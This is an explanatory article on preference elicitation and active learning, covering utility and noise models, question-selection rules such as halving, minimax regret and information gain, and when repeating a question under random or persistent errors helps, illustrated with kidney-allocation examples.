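# Repeated questions in preference elicitation and active learning: why systems avoid them, and what happens when people change their answers

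## What is preference elicitation, and what does a system learn from each answer?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person values by asking them questions and fitting a mathematical model to the answers. The person (the respondent) usually sees two options and picks one. After enough picks, the model can predict choices that the respondent has never faced. Marketing researchers use the method to learn which product features matter to customers, and AI companies train language models partly on comparisons of this kind. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) was motivated by the work of the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, in a city where over 66,000 people are homeless on any given night and 22,769 housing units become free in a year. The agency's officials can say which of two allocation policies they prefer, but it is much harder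 for them to spell out in full how they weigh efficiency against fairness.

Preference elicitation developed in several disciplines. In psychology, L. L. Thurstone made pairwise comparison a scientific method in 1927. Economists after Paul Samuelson inferred preferences from what people buy, and decision analysts developed multi-attribute utility theory, which treats an option as a list of attributes and assigns a value to each. By the late 1970s marketing researchers had conjoint analysis, a type of survey in which customers compare products described by their attributes. In adaptive versions, a customer's earlier answers determine the next question, and in the early 2000s Olivier Toubia and colleagues developed polyhedral methods, which use geometry to choose these questions. Computer scientists took up the problem at about the same time, and Vayanos and colleagues trace that research to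 Bayesian work by Urszula Chajewska and Craig Boutilier. Machine learning researchers contributed active learning, the general study of programs that choose their own training examples.

### Why a system infers preferences

People do not have a number in mind for every option, although asking for one would be simpler. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) describes asking for such numbers as typically too demanding. Vayanos and colleagues note that users do not know their own weights, since otherwise they would simply report them.

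Asking about every pair of options is practical only when there are very few options. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) described kidney patients by age, drinking and general health, with two possible values for each. That makes eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs, and each of the 289 participants was asked about all 28. The number of pairs grows quickly as the descriptions become more detailed. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) used four features with three values each in one study, which gives 6,561 possible comparisons, and five more finely graded features in another, which gives 5,760,000. Those counts treat A against B and B against A as separate comparisons. Even half of the larger list would take nine months of nonstop answering at about 8.5 seconds an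 answer, the average for the comparisons that the researchers timed in that study. Their participants answered 60 comparisons per session. Conjoint surveys typically stop at around ten, to avoid tiring people.

So the system has to generalise. It assumes that some rule lies behind the answers and uses a few of them to infer that rule.

### One pair of patients

Suppose one kidney is available and two patients need it. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the pair of patients below from the Boerstler study. The weights in the last column are invented for an imaginary respondent.

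| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly work hours | 10 | 30 | 0.05 |
| Years of life gained | 25 | 25 | 0.10 |
| Elderly dependents | 3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |

A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, so that the respondent prefers the option with the higher number. Researchers most often assume a linear one:

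u(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here x lists an option's d features and w lists the weight the respondent puts on each. With the weights in the table, patient A scores 0.5 + 2.5 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 4.9 and patient B scores 1.5 + 2.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 4.2. A query is one question put to the respondent, here "A or B?". A respondent who answers without error chooses x over x′ exactly when u(x) > u(x′), so this respondent gives the kidney to A.

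The word "utility" can mislead readers who know it from ethics. Keswani and colleagues point out that the set-up doesn't assume a utilitarian theory. Someone who scores patients lower for past misbehaviour also has a utility function in this sense, and people don't have to calculate the sum consciously.

The system never sees the weights. It sees the answer "A", and under the error-free rule that answer is worth one inequality. Only the differences between the patients count, because w·x_A > w·x_B is the same statement as w·(x_A − x_B) > 0. For this pair it comes to

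3 × w(dependents) + 4 × w(waiting) > 20 × w(work hours)

This means that three more dependents and four more years of waiting outweigh 20 more hours of work a week. A rival set of weights with 0.10 on work hours and everything else unchanged fails the test, with 1.7 on the left and 2.0 on the right, so the system can discard it. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes the weights not yet ruled out as a region. Each answer cuts the region in two with a flat boundary, and the system keeps the piece that agrees with the answer.

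The system learns nothing from this answer about the weight on years of life gained, since both patients gain 25. It also can't determine the overall scale of the weights from any number of error-free answers, because doubling all four weights leaves every choice unchanged. Researchers therefore set the scale by convention, for instance by requiring the weights to sum to one.

### The Bradley-Terry model

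Real respondents are less tidy, and someone who only slightly prefers A will sometimes say B. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the choice a matter of probability:

P(respondent chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the utility difference. It equals 50% when the two utilities are equal and approaches 100% as A's advantage grows. For the imaginary respondent, the difference is 4.9 − 4.2 = 0.7. Since e^−0.7 is about 0.497, the probability of choosing A is 1/1.497, or about 67%, so the same person with the same weights would give the kidney to B about one time in three.

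*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) treats the Bradley-Terry formula as one case of a more general model. In this model, a random error is added to each option's utility, and the respondent chooses the option with the higher total. The probability of choosing A therefore depends on the difference in utility and on how the errors are distributed. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. A normal distribution gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model, and with no error the respondent always chooses the option with the higher utility.

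The overall scale of the weights now matters, because larger weights describe a more consistent respondent. For example, doubling all the weights increases the difference between the patients to 1.4, which raises the probability of choosing A to 80%.

A single answer also gives the system less information than before. Suppose the system considers only two candidates, the weights in the table and the rival set with 0.10 on work hours, and assigns them equal probability. The rival set puts A behind by 0.3 but still gives the answer "A" a probability of 43%, so the system can no longer rule out the rival set when the respondent says "A". By Bayes' rule, it can only raise its confidence in the table's weights from 50% to 0.67/(0.67 + 0.43), or about 61%. Whether a system ever has a reason to repeat a query depends heavily on which of these two models of the respondent it starts from.

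### The elicitation loop

Keswani and colleagues set out the basic procedure as a short loop:

1. Choose a query, that is, two options to compare.
2. Put it to the respondent and record the answer.
3. Refit the model, by finding the utility function that best matches all the answers so far.
4. Repeat until the budget of questions runs out.

The refitting step searches a fixed set of candidate utility functions, called the hypothesis class. In the kidney example, this might be all linear functions of the four features, in which case any standard linear classification method will work. Boerstler and colleagues estimated Bradley-Terry weights for each participant with a regression on the differences between the two patients. Wei and colleagues describe a variant that keeps the whole region of weights not yet ruled out and stops once that region is small enough.

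The system can choose each query by drawing two options at random, or it can be an active learner and use the answers so far to pick the comparison that should reveal the most about the person's preferences.

How many questions this saves depends on what the system is trying to learn. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, studied the demanding case of learning a complete ranking from error-free answers. Ordinary sorting ranks n objects with about n log₂ n comparisons, or about 660 for 100 objects. Jamieson and Nowak then assumed that each object has a known position in a space of d dimensions and that the respondent ranks objects by how close they are to an ideal point. Under these assumptions, their adaptive algorithm needs on average only a constant multiple of d log n comparisons, because it asks only questions whose answers it can't work out from earlier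 ones. For 100 objects in two dimensions, d log₂ n is about 13. A system that picks pairs at random needs almost all of the 4,950 possible comparisons. They compare their approach to an eye test, in which the doctor finds one prescription among millions with a handful of "better or worse?" questions, including a few repeats in case the patient gets one wrong.

Random comparisons work reasonably well for predicting a respondent's choices, which is a more modest goal than recovering the weights behind them. Ge and colleagues prove that, if the answers contain no errors, the number of random comparisons needed to predict choices with a given accuracy grows only in proportion to the number of features. But for many distributions of pairs, no practical number of random comparisons is enough to recover the weights, even if every answer is correct. A system that chooses its own comparisons can recover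 them efficiently, with or without errors in the answers. In the kidney example, if every pair happened to match on years of life gained, the system would predict the respondent's choices on such pairs perfectly well but never learn how much the respondent values a year of life.

### What the loop takes for granted

Keswani and colleagues identify three assumptions behind the use of active learning here, and they doubt that moral preferences satisfy them.

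One assumption is that preferences are stable. The same weights must produce every answer, and the order of the questions must not affect the answers. If the respondent's weights change partway through, the system fits a single function to answers that came from two different functions.

Another is that the hypothesis class is suitable, meaning it contains something close to the way the respondent really decides. Linear functions cannot represent a respondent who cares greatly about five extra years of life when a patient stands to gain five, but much less when the patient already stands to gain 20. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) handles these diminishing returns by taking the logarithm of the years gained. Linear functions of the plain features also cannot represent a respondent who gives dependents more weight when the patient is young,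 or one who applies a cut-off at age 50 and otherwise ignores age. Such people may be consistent, but they look erratic to the system because no linear function fits their answers.

A similar problem arises when a system fits one function to many people. Freedman and colleagues pooled all their participants' answers into a single score for each kind of patient. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) argues that the participants' preferences varied too much to be pooled this way.

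The remaining assumption is that noise is limited. Wei and colleagues make the strictest version of it, assuming that the respondent has one true utility function and that every answer is given and recorded without mistakes. Their method and the older polyhedral methods need this because a single wrong answer can remove the part of the region that contains the true weights. Bayesian methods, which keep probabilities over the weights, can tolerate some errors. Bradley-Terry noise is fairly benign, since it produces most of its errors where the two options are almost equally good. But Ge and colleagues prove that it can still be a serious problem for a system that cannot choose its pairs. If all the pairs are near-ties, each answer is barely better than a coin toss, and the number of answers required grows exponentially as the tolerated error shrinks. An active learner can choose its pairs,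 but some of the most popular selection rules favor near-ties by design.

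## How does an active learner choose its next question, and why not one it has already asked?

For each question it could ask, an active learner calculates how much every possible answer would improve its current knowledge, then asks the question with the largest predicted improvement. Selection rules measure this improvement in different ways. Some count the candidate weights that an answer rules out, while others measure the reduction in the harm a bad decision could still do, or the fall in uncertainty, measured in bits. If the respondent never makes errors, nearly all of these rules give a score of zero to a question the respondent has already answered.

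### Eight possible weights

The imaginary respondent from the kidney example puts a weight of 0.30 on an elderly dependent and 0.20 on a year of waiting, so one dependent is worth 1.5 years on the waiting list. Suppose the system knows only that this exchange rate, t, is one of eight equally likely values: 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 7.5 years. Each question compares patient A, who has one more dependent, with an otherwise identical patient B, who has waited k years longer, where k is a whole number from 1 to 7. A respondent who makes no errors chooses A exactly when t is greater than k.

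| Question | Extra years B has waited (k) | Answer | Values of t still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | B | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | B | 0.5, 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | A | 1.5 |

Each answer rules out half of the remaining values, so three answers are enough because 2³ = 8. No strategy can guarantee fewer, since two answers have only four possible combinations. A system that worked upwards from k = 1 would need about 4.4 questions on average. With 1,024 possible values, halving takes ten questions, while working upwards takes more than 500 on average.

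### Halving the version space

The version space is the set of hypotheses that agree with every answer so far. In the example it starts with eight values of t and ends with one. Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, studied the general form of this search. The system chooses the question q that maximises

min{π(S_A), π(S_B)}

Here S is the version space, S_A and S_B are the parts of it that predict the answers A and B, and π is the probability the system gave to those hypotheses at the start. The score is highest when the two parts are equally probable. On average, the answer removes hypotheses with a total probability of

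2π(S_A)π(S_B) / π(S)

because the answer A removes S_B, the answer B removes S_A, and each happens with a probability proportional to the part that survives. In the example, the question with k = 4 removes four of the eight values. The question with k = 6 removes two values or six, depending on the answer, and three on average.

Dasgupta proves that this average can only fall as the version space shrinks, so waiting never makes a question more useful. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, treat this as a case of diminishing returns and compare it to placing sensors, where one more sensor adds less coverage when many are already in place. They show from this property alone that the halving rule comes close to the best possible strategy.

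Halving does not always match the best strategy, because it looks only one question ahead. Dasgupta constructs a case with 2n + 1 hypotheses of very unequal probability in which the best strategy needs fewer than three questions on average and halving needs at least n/2. When all N hypotheses are equally likely, halving needs at most 4 ln N times as many questions as the best strategy. For eight weights, that limit is about eight times as many, although halving is in fact optimal in the kidney example. In some problems, choosing questions cleverly hardly helps. If each hypothesis picks out a fixed small number of items from a pool, and all such sets are equally likely, every strategy has to ask about at least an eighth of the pool on average.

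With several unknown weights, the version space has several dimensions, and the system has to estimate volumes to halve it. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) describes one such rule, maximum volume removal, in which the system looks for the pair of options whose less helpful answer would remove the most volume. The calculation is slow enough that the respondent has to wait for each new question, so the method generates several questions at once.

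A cheaper approximation comes from Tong and Koller (2001), in *Support Vector Machine Active Learning with Applications to Text Classification*. A support vector machine is a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the examples it has already seen. For preferences, each example is the difference between two options, and the boundary separates the pairs where the model predicts A from those where it predicts B. In the linear case, the system picks the pair with the smallest distance to that boundary:

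|ŵ·(x_A − x_B)| / ‖x_A − x_B‖

where ŵ is the current best guess at the weights. In other words, it picks the pair that its best guess rates as most nearly equal. This tends to halve the version space because each question cuts the region of possible weights in two, and a cut that passes close to the middle tends to leave two similar pieces. It works less well when the region is long and thin, since a cut near the middle can then run along the region and leave most of its length untouched. Keswani and colleagues used the rule as one of two active learning methods in their computer simulations of moral preferences.

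### Asking only what the decision needs

Often the system only needs to make a good decision, which doesn't require knowing the exact weights. Suppose one kidney is available for two new patients, C and D. C has one more dependent, and D has waited four years longer. Measured in years of waiting, C's advantage is worth t and D's is worth 4. By the respondent's own standards, the system loses 3.5 years' worth of value if it gives the kidney to D and t is really 7.5, or if it gives the kidney to C and t is really 0.5.

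Craig Boutilier and colleagues built a selection rule on this kind of loss, which they call regret. For a set W of possible weights, the maximum regret of an option x is

MR(x, W) = max over w in W and options x′ of [u_w(x′) − u_w(x)]

and the minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any option offers:

MMR(W) = min over x of MR(x, W)

The system then asks the question that leaves the lowest minimax regret after its least helpful answer. This method needs no probabilities, only a list or region of weights that are still possible. In the example, minimax regret starts at 3.5. If the system asks about k = 6 and the respondent chooses B, t can be at most 5.5. Giving the kidney to D then risks a loss of at most 1.5, so minimax regret falls to 1.5. The question with k = 4 reduces minimax regret to zero whatever the answer, because it shows whether t is above or below 4.

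A system that does have probabilities can use the expected value of information instead. Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr applied this idea to preference elicitation in 2000. Let EU*(P) be the expected utility of the best decision available when the system's probabilities over the weights are P:

EU*(P) = max over x of E_P[u_w(x)]

The value of a question is the average improvement in that figure:

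EVOI(q) = Σ P(answer) · EU*(P after the answer) − EU*(P)

In the example, t averages 4, so choosing either patient has an expected utility of 4 at the start. If the system asks the question with k = 4, the answer A raises the average of t to 6, and the system chooses C, which is then worth 6. After the answer B, it chooses D, which is worth 4. The expected utility after asking is the average of these, 5, so the question is worth one year of waiting. The question with k = 6 is worth 0.75 years.

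The best question here asks the respondent to make the actual decision. Paolo Viappiani and Boutilier proved in 2010 that, quite generally, when answers are error-free, the best set of options to ask about is also the best set to recommend. This makes good questions much easier to find, because finding good recommendations is the simpler problem.

Rules based on decisions also let the system stop early. One answer about k = 4 determines which patient should get the kidney, so every further question has a value of zero. A system that halves the version space would ask two more questions to determine that t is 1.5. Those answers would help only with later decisions that depend on t.

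### Information gain

Information gain measures uncertainty by entropy. For a question with two answers, where one has probability p, the entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals one bit when the two answers are equally likely and zero when the system can predict the answer with certainty. Eight equally likely weights amount to three bits of uncertainty, and each answer in the example removes one bit.

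Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, give the rule its usual name, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. It looks for the question x that maximises the expected fall in entropy over the unknown parameters θ, given the data D collected so far:

H[θ | D] − E_y H[θ | y, x, D]

This is hard to compute directly, because the system has to update its probabilities for every possible answer to every candidate question. The same quantity can also take the form

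H[y | x, D] − E_θ H[y | x, θ]

which involves only the entropy of the answer y. The left-hand term is the system's uncertainty about what the respondent will choose. The right-hand term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the system knew the respondent's weights exactly. A question scores well when the candidate weights each make a confident prediction but disagree with one another.

A question about two identical patients shows why the subtraction matters. The system cannot predict the choice, so the left-hand term is a full bit. Knowing the weights would not help, because any respondent has to guess, so the right-hand term is also a full bit and the gain is zero. An older rule, maximum entropy sampling, uses only the left-hand term. Houlsby and colleagues note that it can perform poorly in classification, repeatedly choosing items near the boundary or in regions where the answers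 are mostly noise.

If the respondent makes no errors, the right-hand term is zero and information gain is the entropy of the predicted answer. The gain is then one bit for the question with k = 4, 0.81 bits for k = 6, and 0.54 bits for k = 7. If the system also starts with equal probabilities, the entropy of the weights is the logarithm of the size of the version space, so minimising one minimises the other, and halving and information gain become the same rule.

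Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with eight other methods on three artificial datasets, eight real classification datasets and three preference tasks. They counted how many more examples each method needed to reach 97.5% of the performance achievable with the whole pool of data. On average, every other method needed more examples than BALD, although the closest needed a median of only 1.4 more and had access to the test items. Maximum entropy sampling did poorly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points but matched BALD on one without noise. The preference tasks came from existing numerical datasets, so these results show how efficient the methods are, not how people respond to them.

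### Constructing a question from scratch

All these rules can score a fixed pool of questions. A system can also design the two options itself, which researchers call query synthesis. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, do this with information gain. They describe each option as a point in space and assume that the respondent has an ideal point w and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Their model of errors is

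P(p preferred to q) = Φ( (‖w − q‖² − ‖w − p‖²) / (σ₀ √(‖w − q‖⁴ + ‖w − p‖⁴)) )

where Φ is the logistic function and σ₀ sets the overall level of noise. The numerator is the difference between the two squared distances. The denominator grows with the distances themselves, so the model expects unreliable answers when both options are far from what the respondent wants. It also expects unreliable answers when the options are almost the same.

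Info-Synth constructs a pair in three steps. It places the midpoint between the two options at the mean of its current probability distribution for w, which makes each answer equally likely. It then separates the options along the direction in which it is most uncertain about w. Finally, it searches for the distance between them that makes the answer most predictable for someone whose ideal point is known. Each option ends up roughly the square root of the total remaining variance away from the midpoint, so the options move closer together as the system learns more.

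Info-Synth outperformed random questions and an earlier synthesis method on artificial data, and it had the lowest tracking error in every test on a simulated robot's controls. For fixed datasets, Nadagouda and colleagues use the ideal pair to make a shortlist of real pairs and calculate the information gain only for those. On a dataset of Reddit posts with competing summaries, scoring only the shortlist predicted preferences about as well as scoring every pair and took much less time. That test used one randomly selected user, so it is better evidence about speed than about how people in general answer such questions.

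*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) develops both approaches for model predictive control, a method in which a machine plans its movements ahead. One version picks pairs of trajectories from a fixed dataset based on both uncertainty and diversity, and the other generates new pairs using the controller it has learned so far.

Dasgupta warns that synthesised questions can be unnatural and "bewildering" to the person answering them. For example, a formula could easily produce a kidney patient with 1.6 elderly dependents. Ge and colleagues acknowledge the objection but argue that active learning can still save considerable labour, even if practical systems need tricks to make the questions readable.

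### Why an error-free repeat is worth nothing

Suppose the system asks about k = 6 first and the respondent chooses B. Six values of t remain, from 0.5 to 5.5, and all of them imply the answer B to the same question. If the utility function fully determines the answer, the respondent will choose B again, so repeating the question would give the system no new information. The table shows the effect on each score.

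| Rule | Asking about k = 6 for the first time | Asking about k = 6 again after the answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | removes 3 of 8 values on average | S_A is empty, so it removes 2 × 0 × π(S_B)/π(S) = 0 |
| Minimax regret | falls from 3.5 to 1.5 at worst | W is unchanged, so regret stays at 1.5 |
| Expected value of information | 0.75 years of waiting | 1 × EU*(P) − EU*(P) = 0 |
| Information gain | 0.81 bits | h(1) − 0 = 0 bits |

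This argument applies beyond the kidney example and holds for any number of features. After the first answer, the version space contains only hypotheses that predict that answer. Repeating the question therefore produces the same answer with probability one, removes no hypothesis and leaves the system's probabilities unchanged. Any rule that values a question by the change it makes must score the repeat zero, even if much uncertainty about the respondent remains. With six values of t left, a question about k = 3 would still provide a full bit of information.

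Showing the same patients in the opposite order makes no difference. In the model that Houlsby and colleagues use for preferences, the respondent's choice depends on f(u) − f(v), the difference in utility between options u and v. Swapping the options only changes the sign, so the probability of preferring u to v is one minus the probability of preferring v to u. The same reasoning also rules out some questions the respondent has never seen. Someone who chose B when B had waited two years longer must also choose B when the difference is four years, so asking about k = 4 would be as worthless as repeating a question.

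The distance rule from Tong and Koller is an exception because it only approximates halving. An answered pair still has an ordinary distance from the boundary, so the rule does not automatically exclude it. The support vector machine keeps the boundary as far from all the answered pairs as it can, so the system will normally find an unanswered pair that lies closer. If there isn't one, the rule on its own may choose an answered pair again.

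Many implementations prevent repeats by deleting each question from the pool after the respondent answers it. After each query, the loop in *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreements* (2021) moves the chosen item x* and its label into the labelled data and sets D_u = D_u \ x*, where D_u is the pool of unlabelled items. When answers are error-free, the deletion does no harm and saves some computing. But it also applies when answers contain errors, so the system can't repeat a question even if its own scoring rule would give the repeat a high value.

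A question's score falls to zero only after the system receives the answer, so a system that prepares several questions at once would fill the batch with copies of the best one if it scored each separately. It has to choose the questions together, so that each adds information the others don't.

### Errors that come back

Repeats are also worthless under persistent noise, where the same question always produces the same error. For instance, a respondent might misread a particular description the same way every time. Golovin and Krause's general set-up fits this case. Each item has a fixed, initially unknown state that the system observes when it picks the item. That state need not be the correct answer, and observing it again reveals nothing new.

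Suppose 10% of questions have a persistent error, meaning that the person gives the same wrong answer every time. The answer B to the question with k = 4 then raises the probability that t is below 4 from 50% to 90%, not to 100%, and the information gain falls from one bit to 0.53. Asking the same question again leaves the probability at 90%, because the person would repeat the answer whether it was right or wrong. If errors on different questions are unrelated, the system can learn more by asking about k = 3 or k = 5. Repeating a question can help if the noise is independent, because each answer has a separate chance of error and the second can correct the first.

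### What a repeat costs the respondent

Repeats also have practical drawbacks. Keswani and colleagues describe long series of comparisons as onerous and expensive, and each repeat takes the place of a new question. A session of 60 comparisons, the number in the Boerstler study, covers only 30 different pairs if the system asks everything twice. In a ten-question conjoint survey, three repeats leave room for only seven different questions. Respondents also get more tired with every extra question and may answer later ones, including new ones, less carefully.

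People also notice repeats. Someone who sees the same two patients again may be annoyed, or may suspect that their first answer was wrong and change it for that reason alone. Others will remember their answer and repeat it to be consistent, so the second answer reflects their memory and reveals little about their preferences. Even a random mistake then behaves much like persistent noise, because the respondent remembers and repeats it. A system that wants a useful second answer may therefore have to wait or ask other questions first.

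### The price of trusting every answer

Halving is fast because it treats each answer as final, but this also means it cannot recover from a mistake. Suppose the respondent's true t is 1.5, but they mistakenly choose A on the question with k = 4. The system discards every value below 4, including the true one. The next questions use k = 6 and then k = 5, and the respondent correctly chooses B both times. The system then estimates t as 4.5, three times the true value, and reports no remaining uncertainty.

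Early mistakes cause the largest errors in this example. A wrong answer to the second question alone would lead to 2.5, and a wrong answer to the third alone would lead to 0.5. If the respondent gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently on each question, the chance of three correct answers is 0.9³, or 73%, so the system ends with the wrong weight 27% of the time. With ten halvings, it would be wrong 65% of the time.

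Assuming a constant error rate overstates the method's reliability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, errors are most common when the options are nearly equal, and halving produces increasingly close pairs. With the respondent's original weights, the two patients differ by 0.5 in utility when k = 4 and by only 0.1 when k is 2 or 1. The chances of a correct answer are 62%, 52% and 52%, so all three answers are correct only 17% of the time. This respondent is very noisy, but the pattern applies to any respondent who finds close comparisons harder.

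More questions of the same kind would not expose the mistake. The halving rule only selects questions for which some remaining hypotheses predict A and others predict B, so at least one hypothesis survives either answer, and the respondent never gets a chance to contradict an earlier answer. Repeating the question with k = 4 could produce a contradiction, since the respondent would probably choose B this time, which would rule out every remaining hypothesis. But the system has given that answer a probability of zero, so it calculates that repeating the question has no value.

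## If answers contain random errors, does asking again help?

Asking again helps if the errors are independent. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, assumes that the respondent answers correctly with a probability above one half each time a question is asked, regardless of earlier answers. Golovin and Krause think this model may suit measurement errors, but point out that errors are persistent in some applications. In a survey, a slip of the mouse would be an independent error, while a lasting misunderstanding of the term "elderly dependent" would be persistent.

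Suppose the respondent has one fixed utility function, so that any change of answer must involve an error.

### What a second answer is worth

In this version of the example with eight equally likely values of t, the number of years of waiting that one dependent is worth, the respondent answers any question wrongly 10% of the time, and each error is independent of the others. The first answer is as informative as it was with persistent errors. The question with k = 4 provides 0.53 bits, and the answer B raises the probability that t is below 4 to 90%.

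The difference lies in the repeat. The system would expect it to produce B again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Since h(0.1) = 0.47 bits of the uncertainty about any answer is pure noise, the repeat is worth

h(0.82) − h(0.1) = 0.68 − 0.47 = 0.21 bits

A second B would raise the probability to 98.8%, and an A would cancel the first answer and return the probability to 50%. But the question with k = 2, which the respondent hasn't seen yet, is worth 0.53 bits, so a system that maximises information gain asks that one, even though the repeat now has some value.

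New questions don't keep this advantage for long. In the failed search described earlier, t was really 1.5, but a mistaken A at k = 4 led the error-free system to 4.5. A system that allows for 10% errors asks the same three questions (k = 4, 6 and 5). After the same answers, it gives 4.5 a probability of only 63% and the four values below 4 a combined 28%. The table shows how useful each possible fourth question would be.

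| Extra years B has waited (k) | Already asked? | Value under independent noise (bits) | Value under persistent noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2 | No | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 3 | No | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.44 | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.19 | 0 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.04 | 0 |
| 7 | No | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Under independent noise, the best fourth question is a repeat of the one the respondent got wrong. The respondent will probably choose B this time, and the system will then assign a 78% probability to t being below 4. Under persistent noise, with unrelated errors on different questions, a repeat would produce the same mistake, but the system can still recover by asking about k = 3 instead. If the respondent chooses B there, the probability that t is below 4 rises to 73%.

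Repeats also become the best choice near the end of a search, even if the respondent has made no mistakes. Suppose only t = 1.5 and t = 2.5 remain, with equal probability. These values predict different answers only at k = 2, so that question is worth 0.53 bits and every other question provides no information. After one answer the odds are nine to one, and a repeat is worth 0.21 bits. If the repeat contradicts the first answer, the odds return to even and a third attempt is worth 0.53 bits.

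*Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that any reliable search must spend questions in this way. The task is to find where an item belongs in a sorted list of n items, when each comparison is wrong with probability p. Any method needs about

log₂ n / (1 − h(p))

comparisons to find the right neighbourhood. It also needs, on average, at least about

2 ln(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) ln((1 − p)/p))

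comparisons with the item's two immediate neighbours if its chance of failure is to stay below δ. With 1,024 possible positions, 10% errors and a 1% chance of failure, these formulas give about 19 and 5. Only two questions involve the immediate neighbours, so at least three of those five comparisons have to be repeats.

### Taking a majority vote

The simplest way to use repeats is to ask each question an odd number of times and accept the most common answer. If each answer is wrong with probability e, independently, a vote of three is wrong with probability

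3e²(1 − e) + e³

If each answer has a 15% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, taking the majority of three answers lowers the error rate to 6.1%. Taking the majority of five lowers it to 2.7%. If the errors are persistent, so that a person repeats the same wrong answer each time, the error rate stays at 15% no matter how many times the question is asked.

If the system asks each question enough times, it can treat the majority answer as correct and search as if the respondent made no errors. Matti Kääriäinen proposed such a method in 2006, and Richard Karp and Robert Kleinberg analysed it for binary search in 2007. Chen, Hassani and Krause write in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) that independent repeats effectively reduce the noisy problem to the noise-free one.

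Nowak uses this method as a benchmark. If halving needs n₀ questions without noise and the system asks each of them R times, it finds the correct hypothesis with probability at least

1 − n₀ e^(−R(1/2 − α)²)

where α is the highest error rate on any question. In the kidney example with 10% errors, asking each of the three questions five times raises the chance of finding the right weight from 73% to 97.5%, at a cost of 15 answers. The formula is more pessimistic and requires 26 answers per question to guarantee even 95%.

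Voting works badly when the two options are nearly equal. With the respondent's original weights and Bradley-Terry errors, a vote of three at k = 2 raises the chance of a correct result only from 52% to 54%, and reaching 90% would take about 650 answers. Since the formula squares the margin over chance, (1/2 − α), a respondent with half the margin needs about four times as many repeats. Halving tends to end on such close comparisons, so a system that votes on every question may use most of its questions on them.

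A respondent can also make both kinds of error. Suppose someone permanently misunderstands 5% of the questions and also slips at random on 5% of occasions. A single answer is then wrong 9.5% of the time, and repeating the questions can't bring this below 5%. This person would still give the same answer twice to about 90% of repeated questions, so high agreement doesn't prove that the answers are accurate.

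### Updating after each answer

Voting throws away information, because a result of 3–2 counts the same as 5–0. It also uses the same number of answers for every question. A system that keeps probabilities can reduce both problems.

Suppose again that only t = 1.5 and t = 2.5 remain. With 10% errors, each answer multiplies the odds of the value it supports by 0.9/0.1 = 9. If the system stops as soon as one value leads by two answers, the odds are 81 to 1, so the system is right 98.8% of the time. This takes 2.4 answers on average, since the first two usually agree. A majority vote of three answers uses more answers and is right only 97.2% of the time.

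The savings are larger over a whole search. A system that updates its probabilities doesn't have to be sure of one answer before asking the next question, because later answers can also reveal an early mistake. Horstein developed this approach, now known as probabilistic bisection, in 1963 for sending a number over an unreliable channel. As *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) explains, the sender transmits whether the number lies above or below the median of the receiver's current probability distribution. The expected distance between the receiver's estimate and the true number falls exponentially with the number of questions.

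Probabilistic bisection repeats a question when the answers move the median back to a place it has already tested, so it needs no special rule for repeats. This happens after the mistake at k = 4, because k = 4 then divides the probability more evenly than any other question.

Nowak extends the idea to hypotheses that have no natural order. His procedure multiplies the probability of every hypothesis that agrees with the answer by 1 − β and that of every other hypothesis by β, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. No hypothesis ever reaches zero. He proves that, after n answers, a slightly randomised version picks the wrong one of N hypotheses with probability at most

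N e^(−λn)

where λ depends on the noise and on how evenly the available questions can divide the hypotheses. The proof requires β to be greater than the true error rate α, so the system has to assume that the respondent is less reliable than they are. It also requires that one can get from any question to any other in small steps, each changing the prediction of only one hypothesis. The kidney example meets this condition, since moving from k to k + 1 changes the prediction for only one value of t.

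For kidney questions with 10% errors, setting β to 0.25 gives the strongest guarantee. Each answer then multiplies the odds by three instead of nine, and λ is 0.1. With 1,024 possible weights, this guarantees 95% reliability after about 100 answers, while Nowak's guarantee for voting needs about 340. In general, the number of answers needed grows in proportion to log(N/δ) with updating and to log N × log(log N/δ) with voting, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. Nowak conjectures that no method that repeats every question can avoid the extra factor.

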